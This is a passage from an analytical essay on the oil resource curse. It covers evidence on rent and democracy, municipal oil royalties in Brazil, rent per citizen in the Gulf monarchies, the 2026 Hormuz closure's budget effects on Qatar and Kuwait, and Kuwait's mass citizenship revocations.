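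Timing also affects how to interpret the effect, because most of these dictatorships were older than their oil wealth. In the 1980s and 1990s, when many other dictatorships fell, the ones with oil were more likely to survive. Ross also concluded in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil hinders democracy, and in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) he described the evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable as robust. Citizens who depend on a ruler's goodwill may be paid for longer under a durable regime, but they have less chance of replacing it if the payments stop.

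Researchers also disagree about what an oil state would have been like without oil. Ross's 2001 estimate holds income constant, so it compares Kuwait with countries about as rich. Without oil, Kuwait would have been much poorer, and poor countries tend to be less democratic. Oil could therefore make a country less democratic than its income would suggest without making it less democratic than it would otherwise have been. In a 2005 article, Michael Herb looked for both harmful and helpful effects and found no consistent support for the idea that oil's net effect on democracy is harmful (abstract in Emirates Economist, *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?*, 2005).

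Herb's approach suits the question of whether finding oil was bad for a country's politics, and Ross's suits the question of whether people in an oil state have the political power that usually comes with their standard of living. The second question is more relevant to security of provision, because rich citizens with few rights have more to lose than poor citizens with equally few rights, and no better way to protect what they have.

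As Herb describes it, a 2014 study by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave tried to estimate how seven countries would have developed if they had not become resource-rent states when the oil price jumped in 1973. The study compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble it before the jump, whose later history served as the estimate. Algeria turned out as the pessimists would expect. Ecuador and Nigeria fit neither the pessimists' account nor that of scholars who think the effect depends on a factor such as the quality of institutions. Seven countries are too few to establish an average, and a mixture that matches a country's past may still miss a later coup or war. But the differences among the seven are a reason to distrust any single worldwide estimate.

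According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that oil makes the rich less afraid of democracy. In a very unequal country, landowners may support a dictator because they expect elected governments to tax them heavily. They have less to fear if oil revenue, rather than their taxes, can pay for schools and pensions.

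### Rights and living standards

Political rights in a country can weaken while its people become better off. Most statistical studies of living standards look at income, and their results depend just as much on the choice of comparison. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner started that debate in 1995 by reporting that countries whose exports consisted largely of natural resources grew more slowly. They too measured resources as a share of GDP, which makes poor countries look rich in resources. Brunnschweiler and Bulte measured abundance instead of dependence and found that countries with more resources grew faster. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik reported in 2006 that resource dependence slowed growth only where institutions were weak.

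Slow growth would not mean that oil left people poorer. A country whose income triples in ten years and then stagnates for thirty has a low average growth rate after the boom, but its people may still be far richer than they would have been without oil. The stagnation matters more than the average for judging security, because the population usually keeps growing while income does not.

Eibl and Hertog found gains in health and schooling in oil states whose rulers felt threatened, and Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) linked non-tax revenue to larger social budgets in dictatorships. But a budget is poor evidence of what reaches people, because an official can record the cost of a school that nobody built or pay a friend twice the going rate to build one. To detect this, researchers need separate records of what governments spent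 and what their citizens received, for many governments under the same laws, and Brazil has such records.

### Oil royalties in Brazilian towns

Brazil's offshore oil gives some coastal towns a large unearned income. The law requires Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, to pay close to 10 per cent of the value of its output in royalties, and municipal governments receive about 30 per cent of that. Part of the money goes to towns that "face" an oilfield, which officials determine by extending municipal boundaries out to sea. In 2000, royalties supplied about 30 per cent of revenue in the 25 municipalities with the most oil per inhabitant.

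Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. Each area consists of one or more municipalities within boundaries that have stayed roughly the same since 1970, before companies found most of the offshore oil. The two groups looked alike in 1970 once the researchers controlled for geography. This comparison isolates the effect of oil much better than one between Norway and Nigeria, because all the areas share a national government, legal system and currency.

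The researchers used only the part of each town's revenue that they could predict from the value of the oil opposite its coast. A town can influence its share of royalties, for example by hosting a pipeline terminal, so a comparison based on all royalties received would also pick up the effects of having a skilled or well-connected mayor.

Towns with oil received more revenue and reported spending more on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households. Caselli and Michaels checked these reports against surveys and administrative records, including measures of housing quality, the supply of schools and clinics, road conditions and the welfare payments people said they had received. Some of these measures improved slightly, others did not change and a few became slightly worse. Household income hardly rose. The population had grown no faster than elsewhere, so newcomers had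 not diluted the benefits.

Caselli and Michaels called the gap between reported spending and results "missing money" and thought embezzlement was the natural explanation. Their evidence is circumstantial. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they used news reports and federal police records to show that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. But journalists and police may look harder at towns that have suddenly become rich, and money can also be lost through incompetence.

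The main weakness is that most of the data come from 2000, when the boom had barely begun. *Brazil's Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies* reports that royalties to municipalities rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, a 27-fold increase after inflation. A town that had received large sums for only a year or two might not have had time to build much. However, later evidence suggests that time was not the main problem. Katovich, in *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, followed municipalities after offshore discoveries and found that where the oil money arrived, revenue and spending rose sharply but public goods did not improve. Municipalities where companies announced a discovery but the money never came did worse, with long-term falls in revenue, investment and public goods.

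These mayors face elections, so the right to vote did not by itself ensure that oil money turned into services. The towns had not cut local taxes when the royalties arrived, so residents were still paying, but this did not protect the new money. Taxpayers who watch a government closely may mainly watch what it does with their own payments. Keeping a small tax to make citizens vigilant might therefore help less than expected in a state that lives on rent.

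### Taxes compared with grants

Caselli and Michaels show that towns wasted much of their untaxed revenue, but governments waste tax revenue too. To tell whether the source matters, researchers have to compare both kinds of revenue in similar places. Gadenne's *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?* (2016) makes this comparison for Brazilian municipalities over 14 years. The untaxed revenue was federal grants, which mayors could spend as freely as local taxes.

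Extra tax revenue came from a national programme that helped towns improve their tax offices, many of which had outdated registers and little ability to make people pay. After five years, each real invested in the programme was raising about one extra real of tax a year. Towns chose whether to apply, and the ambitious ones may have applied first, but the programme's limited capacity, which applicants did not control, determined when each could start. Gadenne used these differences in starting dates to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between towns that wanted it and towns that did not.

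The federal government raises a town's grant each time its population passes one of 14 thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than one just below it, although the two are otherwise very similar.

The additional taxes increased the number of municipal classrooms per school-age child by 4 to 5 per cent. They also raised an index of school quality, which included libraries, computers and sewage connections, by a tenth of a standard deviation. This small improvement would move an average town from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. The same amount of grant money had no effect on school buildings or equipment. Other researchers had found that these grants increased corruption, while Gadenne found no sign that taxes did. Neither kind of money significantly improved local health infrastructure.

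The two results come from different groups of towns, and those that signed up to collect more tax might have spent any money well, including grants. But Gadenne found the same contrast in the few towns that experienced both changes, and that towns resembling the programme's members spent their grants no better than others did. Learning to keep accurate property records and collect what people owe may also make a town government better at running schools, whatever residents think about their taxes, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

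Residents' knowledge seems to be part of the explanation. The gap between taxes and grants was smaller in towns with a local radio station, which may have told people about the public budget. Residents learn of a higher property tax from their bills, but most don't notice a federal grant moving between government accounts. If that is right, untaxed money is dangerous partly because it is easy to hide. Publishing the accounts could then reduce the danger without taxing anyone, but it would not help citizens who know where the money went and cannot punish those who took it.

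Gadenne studied federal grants in Brazil, not oil revenue, but reports that in 2016 Luis Martínez compared local taxes with oil royalties in Colombia and found that increases in tax revenue improved public services. This makes it less likely that the Brazilian result depends on some peculiarity of federal grants. But untaxed money is not always wasted. Gadenne acknowledges that the same grants that did nothing for schools in the study had improved education in the 1980s.

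The case that the source of revenue affects how well elected local governments spend it is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the case that oil changes how countries are governed. But the better evidence comes from places where the national government can audit mayors and courts can convict them. A ruler who controls the auditors and courts can waste more, though he can also spend well without voters or judges forcing him to, as Sultan Qaboos did.

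### Countries that were already rich and democratic

Ross's 2001 model implies that oil does much less political damage in rich countries. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field and exports $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 points out of 10 within five years if its income per head was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Norway, Britain and the United States all found large amounts of oil without any visible loss of democracy. Andersen and Ross cite several studies which found that oil income helps dictatorships survive but on average has no effect on countries that are already democratic.

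All three of those rich countries kept taxing wages, spending and profits, and their economies still needed most of their people's work. Their experience is evidence about what happens when a democracy with a working fiscal contract receives additional money, but much weaker evidence about what happens when rent replaces most of a democracy's tax revenue. Strong courts, parties and newspapers might protect citizens through such a change, or they might themselves depend on the government's need for taxpayers. The country statistics cannot separate these possibilities, because rich, long-established democracies have almost always had both strong institutions and a government that needed taxpayers.

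## Rent per citizen and the durability of provision in Brunei, Qatar and Kuwait

Brunei, Qatar and Kuwait have a great deal of oil or gas and few citizens, so their rulers can pay for good schools and hospitals and still keep plenty for themselves. In 2026 a war cut off most of Qatar's and Kuwait's exports for months, which showed what their governments would protect when they lost that income.

### The same rent among more people

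Rent per citizen explains much of the difference in living standards between the Gulf monarchies. According to World Bank figures reproduced by Noria Research, oil rent in 2021 was 27.6 per cent of GDP in Kuwait, 23.5 per cent in Oman and 10.9 per cent in Bahrain. Kuwait's GDP that year was about $137 billion, so its oil rent was about $38 billion, or $25,000 for each of its roughly 1.5 million citizens. The table repeats the calculation for the other countries. For Saudi Arabia it uses the government's oil revenue, which somewhat understates the rent because the national oil company keeps part of it.

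| Country | Oil income, 2021 | Citizens | Per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | $38bn | 1.5m | $25,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | $150bn | 18.8m | $8,000 |
| Oman | $21bn | 2.8m | $7,500 |
| Bahrain | $4.3bn | 0.72m | $6,000 |

Saudi Arabia had about four times Kuwait's oil income but more than twelve times as many citizens, so its oil income per citizen was about a third of Kuwait's.

Qatar's income comes mainly from natural gas, which these figures leave out, but its budget allows a rough estimate of rent per citizen. Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, put Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 10.7 billion riyals, 75.2 per cent less than a year earlier, which implies about 43 billion riyals ($11.8 billion) in the same quarter of 2025. Qatar does not publish the number of its citizens, but if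 there are about 350,000, as outsiders often estimate, the state received some $34,000 per citizen in those three months of 2025, more than Kuwait received per citizen in all of 2021.

Herb (2015), in *The Wages of Oil*, classes Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as "extreme rentiers". They can afford to offer all their working citizens well-paid government jobs, while the other Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain, cannot. Assuming one citizen in three works, Kuwait's 2021 rent came to about $75,000 per working citizen. The average Kuwaiti government employee earned around $36,000 a year in 2007–08, so the state could pay every working citizen that much and have about half the rent left for hospitals, housing and savings. Oman had only $22,500 of rent per working citizen, so paying them all a Kuwaiti salary would have cost more than its entire rent.

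Kuwait's advantage will shrink unless its rent grows as fast as its number of citizens. At 2 per cent annual growth, the number of citizens doubles in about 35 years, so the same total rent would provide half as much per citizen. Spending can also outgrow the rent. The International Monetary Fund estimates the oil price at which a country's exports cover its imports and the money that foreign workers send home. According to the Belfer Center paper, this price has risen since 2016 in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The average for the Gulf monarchies, weighted by the size of their economies, rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024.

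### A government job as a share of the oil

Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE receive free health care, free education through university, marriage grants, cheap electricity and water, and either large housing grants or interest-free loans. Most of these benefits save citizens money rather than giving them cash. In *The Wages of Oil*, Herb argues that the state gives them cash mainly by employing them. According to official figures, 92 per cent of working Qataris had jobs in the public sector or state-owned companies in 2010, and 88 per cent of working Emiratis were in the public sector in 2008. Kuwait had a larger share of citizens in private jobs, about 20 per cent, but the state paid part of many of their salaries and expected these top-ups to cost $1.6 billion in 2013.

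Kuwait has more or less guaranteed a government job to every graduate since the 1960s. Applicants register with a central Civil Service Commission, wait, and then look for their names in lists in local newspapers. The number of new graduates largely determines how many people the government hires, whether or not ministries need them. There are stories of new employees arriving to find no work and no desk. Kuwait's parliament first investigated the problem in 1963.

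Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, at wages employers can keep low by recruiting in much poorer countries. Many work six days a week, with a second shift starting in the late afternoon. Kuwaiti civil servants typically work seven hours a day, five days a week. In 2006 the UAE's economy minister estimated that government employees worked 180 days a year on average and private-sector employees 275. A new Emirati graduate earned about $26,000 a year in 2005, about $8,000 more than a foreigner with a degree.

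Herb quotes a Kuwaiti researcher who called the bureaucracy a "respectable, and apparently modern means" of sharing out part of the loot. Many citizens regard a government salary as their monthly payment from a national oil trust, which makes the salary hard to cut. Dismissal is rare, and Qataris who lose a state job keep receiving the salary until they have another job. Citizens across the Gulf can typically retire after 20 years with a generous pension.

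Government jobs share oil money less equally than a dividend, which pays everyone the same amount of cash. Between 1999 and the end of 2006, about 98,000 eligible Kuwaitis applied for government jobs and 78,000 received one. In the years with detailed figures, nearly all those who did not get one were women with a high school education or less. Government policy also hurt their chances in the private sector, because cheap foreign labour had driven wages there below what they would accept.

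These jobs also give citizens less bargaining power than the same number of salaried workers would have in most countries. A strike in an office with little to do would do the government little harm. Foreigners keep shops, building sites and many hospitals running, and a government can deport them if they strike. Citizens in the police, the army and the oil industry have more bargaining power.

Kuwait's government has little to cut besides public wages and subsidies, which made up 71 per cent of its budget in 2020–21, according to Noria Research. To reduce total spending by a tenth while leaving both unchanged, it would have had to cut everything else by about a third.

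### Brunei's missing billions

Brunei, a sultanate on the island of Borneo, shows how citizens can become less secure without losing current benefits. It has no personal income tax, and citizens receive free schooling, almost free health care, subsidised fuel, rice and housing, and a flat monthly old-age pension. The government is their main employer, and foreigners do much of the private sector's work. Brunei has only about 330,000 citizens, but its oil and gas fields are much smaller than Qatar's. Its rent per citizen in recent years has probably been around $10,000, closer to Saudi Arabia's than to Kuwait's.

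Bruneians have had very little say in government since 1962. That August, the Brunei People's Party won nearly all the elected seats on the legislative council, and in December its supporters began an armed revolt. British troops flown in from Singapore defeated them. The sultan declared a state of emergency, which he and the present sultan, Hassanal Bolkiah, have renewed ever since. The last national election was in 1965. Hassanal suspended the council in 1984 and revived it in 2004 with members he had appointed.

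The revolt fits Eibl and Hertog's theory that a movement seeking to take over the state can frighten a ruler into providing for everyone. But Brunei had introduced old-age pensions in the 1950s, before the revolt, and the threat faded long ago. A battalion of British Army Gurkhas has stayed in the country, largely at the sultan's expense. In the simple model of revolt described earlier, a ruler with such protection could stop paying citizens altogether. Brunei's sultans have kept paying, so they must have had some other reason, or have found provision too cheap to be worth cutting.

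Nobody outside the palace could check what happened to Brunei's savings. Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the sultan's youngest brother, was finance minister and ran the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the sovereign wealth fund. His business group, Amedeo, collapsed in 1998, owing billions of dollars. The government and the agency then sued him, alleging that he had misappropriated about $14.8 billion. Jefri denied wrongdoing and said the sultan had approved his spending. He settled in 2000, agreeing to return assets, and in 2007 the Privy Council in London, Brunei's highest court of appeal for such cases, enforced the settlement.

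Brunei had perhaps a quarter of a million citizens at the time, so the alleged loss was roughly $60,000 per citizen. Clinics stayed open and the government still did not tax wages, so most people could have lost much of the money that would pay for their future benefits without noticing any change in their present ones. The sultan could hold Jefri to account, but citizens had no elected representatives to ask where the money was. Constitutional amendments in 2004 further weakened citizens' legal position by declaring that the sultan "can do no wrong" and ruling out judicial review of his government's decisions.

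Brunei's government has run deficits in most years since oil prices fell in 2014 and has covered them from its reserves. Citizens' benefits have lasted through more than a decade of weak revenue, which is good evidence that savings can protect provision. The Jefri affair is equally good evidence that nothing protected the savings, and the missing money matters more now that Brunei needs them. The government does not publish the fund's size, so Bruneians cannot work out how long it could keep covering deficits this way.

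### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war between the United States and Iran that began at the end of February 2026 tested Qatar and Kuwait more severely than any recent fall in the oil price. Iran blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf, so Qatar and Kuwait could not deliver most of the oil and gas they had to sell.

| Country | Way around the strait | Oil and gas | Latest budget result |
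|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | None for liquefied gas | Revenue down 75% in the third quarter | Deficit of 22.8bn riyals ($6.3bn) in the third quarter |
| Kuwait | None | Output down 78% in May; about 2m barrels a day by October, against 2.6m before the war | Deficit of 7.1bn dinars ($23.1bn) in the year to March 2026, which included one month of war |
| Saudi Arabia | Pipeline to the Red Sea | Oil revenue down 23% in the third quarter | Deficit of 84bn riyals ($22bn) in the third quarter |
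| Oman | Ports outside the strait | Total state revenue up 16% over nine months | Surplus of 90m rials ($0.2bn) over nine months |

Oman, which has much less rent per citizen than Qatar or Kuwait, fared best. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Oman Posts Third-Quarter Budget Surplus as Revenue Rises 16%* (2026) shows that the government also raised spending by 9 per cent and reduced its debt. Saudi Arabia lost oil revenue, but according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24's *ميزانية الربع الثالث*, its non-oil revenue rose by 20 per cent. High rent per citizen lets a government save more in good years, but it does not make the rent itself safer.

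Qatar's losses grew as the war continued. The budget deficit rose from 10.3 billion riyals in the first quarter to 21.2 billion in the second, the widest since 2016 (Sergie, *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget*, 2026), and 22.8 billion in the third (The Peninsula, *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026*, 2026). The deficit for the first half of the year exceeded the government's original forecast for all of 2026 (Euronews, *Qatar’s budget deficit more than doubles to €5bn in second quarter*, 2026). The economy was 15.7 per cent smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier and 11.8 per cent smaller in the third (Arab News, *Qatar’s real GDP contraction eases to 11.8% in Q3*, 2026). Oil and gas accounted for most of the contraction, while shops, hotels and restaurants grew.

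In August, after reports that Qatar was cutting budgets by 30 per cent, a government spokesman called the reductions precautionary and said that they did not include salaries or capital projects (The Peninsula's *Talk of 30% budgets reduction related to precautionary measures* (2026) reported the statement). The second-quarter accounts in Gulf Times' *Q2 budget deficit hits QR21.2bn* (2026) show how much that protected:

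| Spending, second quarter of 2026 | Billion riyals | Exempt from the cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and wages | 17.6 | Yes |
| Major capital projects | 8.7 | Yes |
| Other current spending | 19.7 | No |
| Minor capital spending | 0.9 | Probably not |

More than half of all spending was therefore exempt. Even if ministries cut everything else by the full 30 per cent, they would save only about 6 billion riyals a quarter, less than a third of the deficit. The government would have to cover the rest with savings, borrowing or asset sales.

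About nine in ten working Qataris are on the state's payroll, so exempting salaries from the cuts protected most citizens' main source of income. The cuts probably fell more heavily on companies that supply ministries and on those companies' foreign workers. Citizens could still suffer if hospitals or schools had less to spend on equipment and maintenance, but they would notice a smaller salary sooner.

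Even at this point, Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the third quarter came to about $8,400 per citizen, or roughly $34,000 at a yearly rate, which is more than Kuwait's rent per citizen in 2021.

Kuwait had no pipeline that could carry its oil around the strait. Within days of the war's start, the state oil company declared force majeure, which excused it from deliveries it could not make. Rahman (2026), in *Kuwait to lift oil output to two million bpd within a week*, reported that production fell to 573,000 barrels a day in May. The company lifted the notice in June, when the strait seemed to be reopening and it expected to reach 2 million barrels a day within a week.

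That recovery was slower than Kuwait had hoped. In August the company's chief executive, Sheikh Nawaf Al-Sabah, called the crisis the worst for Kuwaiti oil since Iraq's invasion in 1990 and would not say how much the country was delivering, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute'*. Iranian strikes had also hit desalination plants, which the population depends on for drinking water. By October production was up to about 2 million barrels a day because more tankers were willing to risk the Strait of Hormuz, according to gCaptain's *Kuwait Oil Output at 75% of Prewar as Hormuz Transits Rise* (2026). In late November the National Bank of Kuwait found that several economic indicators were back at or near pre-war levels, according to the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026).

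Kuwait was already spending far more than it earned before the strait closed. In the fiscal year ending in March 2026, it collected 16.5 billion dinars and spent 23.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). Only the last month of that year fell during the war, so these accounts do not show who bore the cost of the lost exports. The following year's accounts will show much more clearly what the government protected.

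### Savings or influence

One explanation for why provision lasts is that rulers can easily afford it. If a government had no other source of money, its savings would last for roughly

years = savings / (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

If Qatar's third-quarter deficit continued at the same rate for a year, it would total about $25 billion. Outside estimates put the country's sovereign wealth fund at more than $500 billion, enough to cover deficits of that size for about 20 years.

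Kuwait could also maintain its spending for a long time if its oil revenue fell sharply. More than 90 per cent of its government revenue comes from oil. If it lost three quarters of that oil revenue for a year and spent as much as in 2025–26, it would need about 18 billion dinars ($59 billion) from other sources. Outside estimates put its savings at around $1 trillion, enough to cover such a shortfall for about 17 years. These calculations leave out investment returns and the difficulty of selling assets quickly. Kuwait has also long reserved most of its savings for future generations, which makes them harder to use in an emergency. Even so, lenders seem to think it can pay. Al-Anba reported in November that Standard & Poor's had kept Kuwait's credit rating at AA−, a strong grade, with a stable outlook.

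The other explanation is that citizens can still make it hard for their rulers to cut benefits. When Herb wrote, Kuwait's parliament was the most influential in the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, and its members could object loudly when ministers proposed cuts. But Qatar and the UAE, which had no comparable parliament, also provided free services and put about nine in ten working citizens on the public payroll. Generous provision therefore does not require a strong parliament. It is harder to judge whether a parliament makes provision more durable, because none of the three governments had come close to running out of money.

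Citizens can also have influence without a parliament. In a population of only a few hundred thousand citizens, many have relatives in the police, the army or the ministries, and news of a grievance can reach the ruling family quickly. Qatar's choices in 2026 are some evidence of this influence. The government chose to cut operating budgets by 30 per cent and spare salaries, so the cuts fell where citizens would feel them least. It had enough savings to avoid even these cuts, which would save only about $1.7 billion a quarter. But a ruler might have made the same choice out of duty to citizens, and the exemption for capital projects suggests that the government was protecting its own plans as well as citizens' pay.

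Better evidence would come from places where savings and political influence change separately. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, while the country still had enormous savings. If provision lasts only because the state can afford it, the suspension should have made little difference to benefits. But if parliament had been protecting them, the government should have started cutting benefits that members used to defend, such as cheap petrol, long before it needed the money.

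The war makes Kuwait harder to interpret, because any benefit cuts made after February 2026 could be a response to lost exports. Comparing Kuwait with Qatar would help, because both countries lost most of their exports for months, but only Kuwait also lost a powerful parliament. If Kuwait cuts benefits more deeply than Qatar, after allowing for differences in lost revenue and accessible savings, the loss of parliament becomes a more likely explanation.

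Another test is whether a rich state keeps providing benefits to small groups with little influence. These benefits cost the state almost nothing, so they should be safe if provision depends on affordability. If it depends on influence, such a group may lose its benefits even when the saving is trivial. The test should include people whose citizenship the state revokes, as Kuwait has been doing on a large scale.

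## Citizenship as the gate to benefits

In Kuwait and the other Gulf monarchies, free schooling, housing grants and government jobs go to citizens. By deciding who is a citizen, these governments also decide who shares in the oil money. Since March 2024, Kuwait's government has taken citizenship from at least 71,000 people, or nearly one citizen in twenty.

When the rent is fixed, excluding people from citizenship leaves more for the ruler or the remaining citizens. If N citizens share rent R equally and the government removes m of them, each remaining citizen's share rises from R/N to R/(N − m). Kuwait's oil rent of about $38 billion in 2021 would give 1.545 million citizens $24,600 each. Without the 71,000, the others would get about $25,800 each, a gain of $1,200 a year. Kuwaitis have not received this money, but the calculation shows why citizens might not mind others losing their citizenship.

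### Kuwait's revocations

Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 divides citizens into two classes. Kuwaitis "by origin" come from families that settled there before 1920 and stayed, and the rest are naturalised. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, the fullest account of the campaign to revoke citizenship, explains why the register was unreliable from the start. Townspeople could produce land deeds and travel papers, but Bedouin herders often had neither. Later, Jaber al-Ali, a member of the ruling family, registered many Bedouin as citizens by origin to win parliament's support for his bid to become crown prince. Between 1963 and 1975 the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 to 45 per cent.

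Emir Mishal Al-Sabah came to power in December 2023 and called for a review of citizenship files. The first decree of the campaign, on 4 March 2024, stripped 11 people of their citizenship. Later that month the authorities opened a hotline for Kuwaitis to report forgers and people with a second nationality. Revocations rose steeply from October, five months after the emir suspended parliament.

New decree-laws widened the grounds for revoking citizenship as the campaign went on. International IDEA's *Cabinet approves amendments to citizenship law* (2024) summarises changes the cabinet approved in September 2024. Foreign wives of Kuwaiti men would no longer become citizens automatically, and the government could revoke citizenship for offences against religion or the emir, for dismissal from a state job on disciplinary grounds, or for threats to the country's "economic or social systems".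 The changes became law that December as Decree-Law 116. Days later, Decree-Law 158 set out what would happen to the benefits of people who lost citizenship. The Times Kuwait reported that the state would recover all benefits from people who had obtained citizenship by fraud, while the cabinet could let people who lost it for certain other reasons keep some of theirs.

Decree-Law 52 of April 2026 went further. Its grounds include links to foreign political entities and "acts affecting loyalty to the country", according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues Major Amendments to Kuwaiti Citizenship Law Under New Decree* (2026). The decree also classified all nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty, which puts them beyond judicial review, as Gulf News' *Kuwait issues major amendments to citizenship law under new decree* confirms. Kuwaiti courts had long been reluctant to hear such cases. In July,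 the government ended naturalisation altogether, according to the human rights group ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). In August, it permanently barred naturalised citizens from voting, as IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* reports, although it is unclear whether Kuwait will hold another election.

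Many people learn from lists of names in the official gazette that they are no longer Kuwaiti. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Withdraws Citizenship from 2,192 People and Their Dependents* describes one batch, announced in eight decrees. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) describes a batch of at least 415 in October 2026 that reportedly included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported another on 6 December. People can complain to a grievance committee, but it answers to the cabinet, which also approves revocations. A Finnish government briefing, Maatietopalvelu's *Obtaining and losing Kuwaiti citizenship* (2026), cites a February 2026 report which found that nobody had regained citizenship through the committee.

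### Fraud, and people who had not committed any

The government says it is correcting fraud, revoking the citizenship of people who secretly hold a second nationality and undoing irregular naturalisations. Arab Times' *Kuwait rewrites citizenship blueprint, ditches Article 8* (2024) reports that the interior minister, Sheikh Fahad Yousef, has also spoken of ending "purchasing loyalties". Some of the fraud was real. New Lines describes a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received another man's citizenship file with the shepherd's photograph on it.

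But most of those affected had acquired citizenship legally, according to New Lines. The largest group was foreign women who had married Kuwaiti men and given up their original nationality, as the law required. An independent media tracker, the Newsroom Initiative, estimated that 31,703 of them lost their citizenship between December 2024 and February 2025. The government had changed the rule and applied it to existing marriages, some decades old. Others had received citizenship for exceptional service, among them the singer Nawal Al Kuwaitia. Asked why artists had lost theirs, the minister replied that they had already been paid for their work.

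The government and its critics disagree about what these people lost. Kuwait's delegation told a UN committee in August 2026 that they and their families could keep working, draw pensions, study on scholarships and remain in the country (UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026) summarises the meeting). Stockwood's (2026) report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, found that people without a valid identity card could not access their bank accounts, jobs, pensions, schools or health care. These accounts may both be partly true, because someone can have a right to treatment but be unable to get it when the clinic no longer accepts their card. Women Journalists Without Chains' *Kuwait’s citizenship revocation crisis* also reports that public schools dismissed children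 and that some lost state scholarships.

The main exemptions came with conditions. The government promised to treat the wives much like Kuwaitis if they began applying for another nationality within three months and obtained it within a year. The minister said they would also need a clean "security file". People naturalised for exceptional service could keep free education and state jobs, though not managerial ones, but they too would lose everything if they failed to produce a foreign passport. By early 2026, the minister said in ARY News' *Kuwait to enact new citizenship law*, more than 60 per cent of the wives had returned to their original nationality and kept full rights in Kuwait. Up to 40 per cent, perhaps 12,000 women, had not, and some countries do not readily take back people who renounced their nationality.

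Kuwait has reversed revocations before, though the reversals have not always lasted. The New Arab's *Who truly belongs?* (2026) reports that the state stripped opponents of citizenship during the protests of the early 2010s, then restored citizenship to several people in 2017, 2018 and 2023. The preacher Nabil Al-Awadi, who regained his citizenship in 2018, lost it again in April 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026).

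### How many people

| Figure | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 50,000 by August 2025 | Interior minister | Official, but out of date |
| 71,059 by 15 April 2026 | Newsroom Initiative's count of gazette decrees | The firmest, though it leaves out dependants whom the decrees do not name |
| About 70,000 by September 2026 | Gulf Centre for Human Rights | Seems to rest largely on the same count |
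| 250,000 to 300,000, with dependants | An anonymous academic whom New Lines quotes; the Gulf Centre gives the same range | Weak: nobody has published a calculation |

The government stopped announcing regular totals in September 2025, and its delegation gave none when members of the UN committee asked. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) cites press reports and unnamed local sources for its higher figure.

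The higher figure is possible but requires large families. A wife's children normally get their citizenship from their Kuwaiti father, so they should keep it when she loses hers. If the 31,703 wives had no dependants who lost citizenship, the other 39,000 or so named people would need an average of 4.5 to 5.8 dependants each to reach the range. A grandfather who lost his citizenship could easily have more than that, but many of the people on the lists are themselves dependants, including most of those in the October batch. Even 300,000 would be 19 per cent of citizens, less than the "almost a quarter" that Stockwood gives.

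### Whether the motive was money

bne IntelliNews suggests that Kuwait is narrowing the circle of people entitled to benefits because it can no longer afford them. The outlet offers this as its own inference, and the timing is against it. The campaign began two years before the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, when Kuwait had enormous savings. The government also promised that the largest group would keep its benefits, which would be an odd thing to do if the purpose was to save money.

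Politics explains more about the revocations. Jaber al-Ali's faction had wanted Bedouin voters because parliament had to confirm the crown prince. Most naturalised Kuwaitis are Bedouin, and Bedouin later became the core of the parliamentary opposition. An emir who rules without parliament does not need their votes. Clingendael's *Kuwait after May 2024* (2026), a Dutch policy brief, treats the revocations as part of the emir's consolidation of power. In May 2026 the authorities took citizenship from the father and brothers of an exiled opponent, Fawaz Al-Kathiri, who had already lost his own (Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026)). But one young Bedouin man told New Lines that the regime was simply applying a law that had never suited Kuwaiti society.

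The war also interrupted the campaign. The government stopped its weekly announcements while Iranian missiles were falling on the country, then removed more than 2,000 people within days of the ceasefire. Officials may have been busy, but the pause would also make sense if a ruler avoids dividing citizens when he needs them united.

Whatever the motive, Kuwait's wealth did not protect the people on the lists. This suggests that people can lose benefits even when the state can easily afford them.

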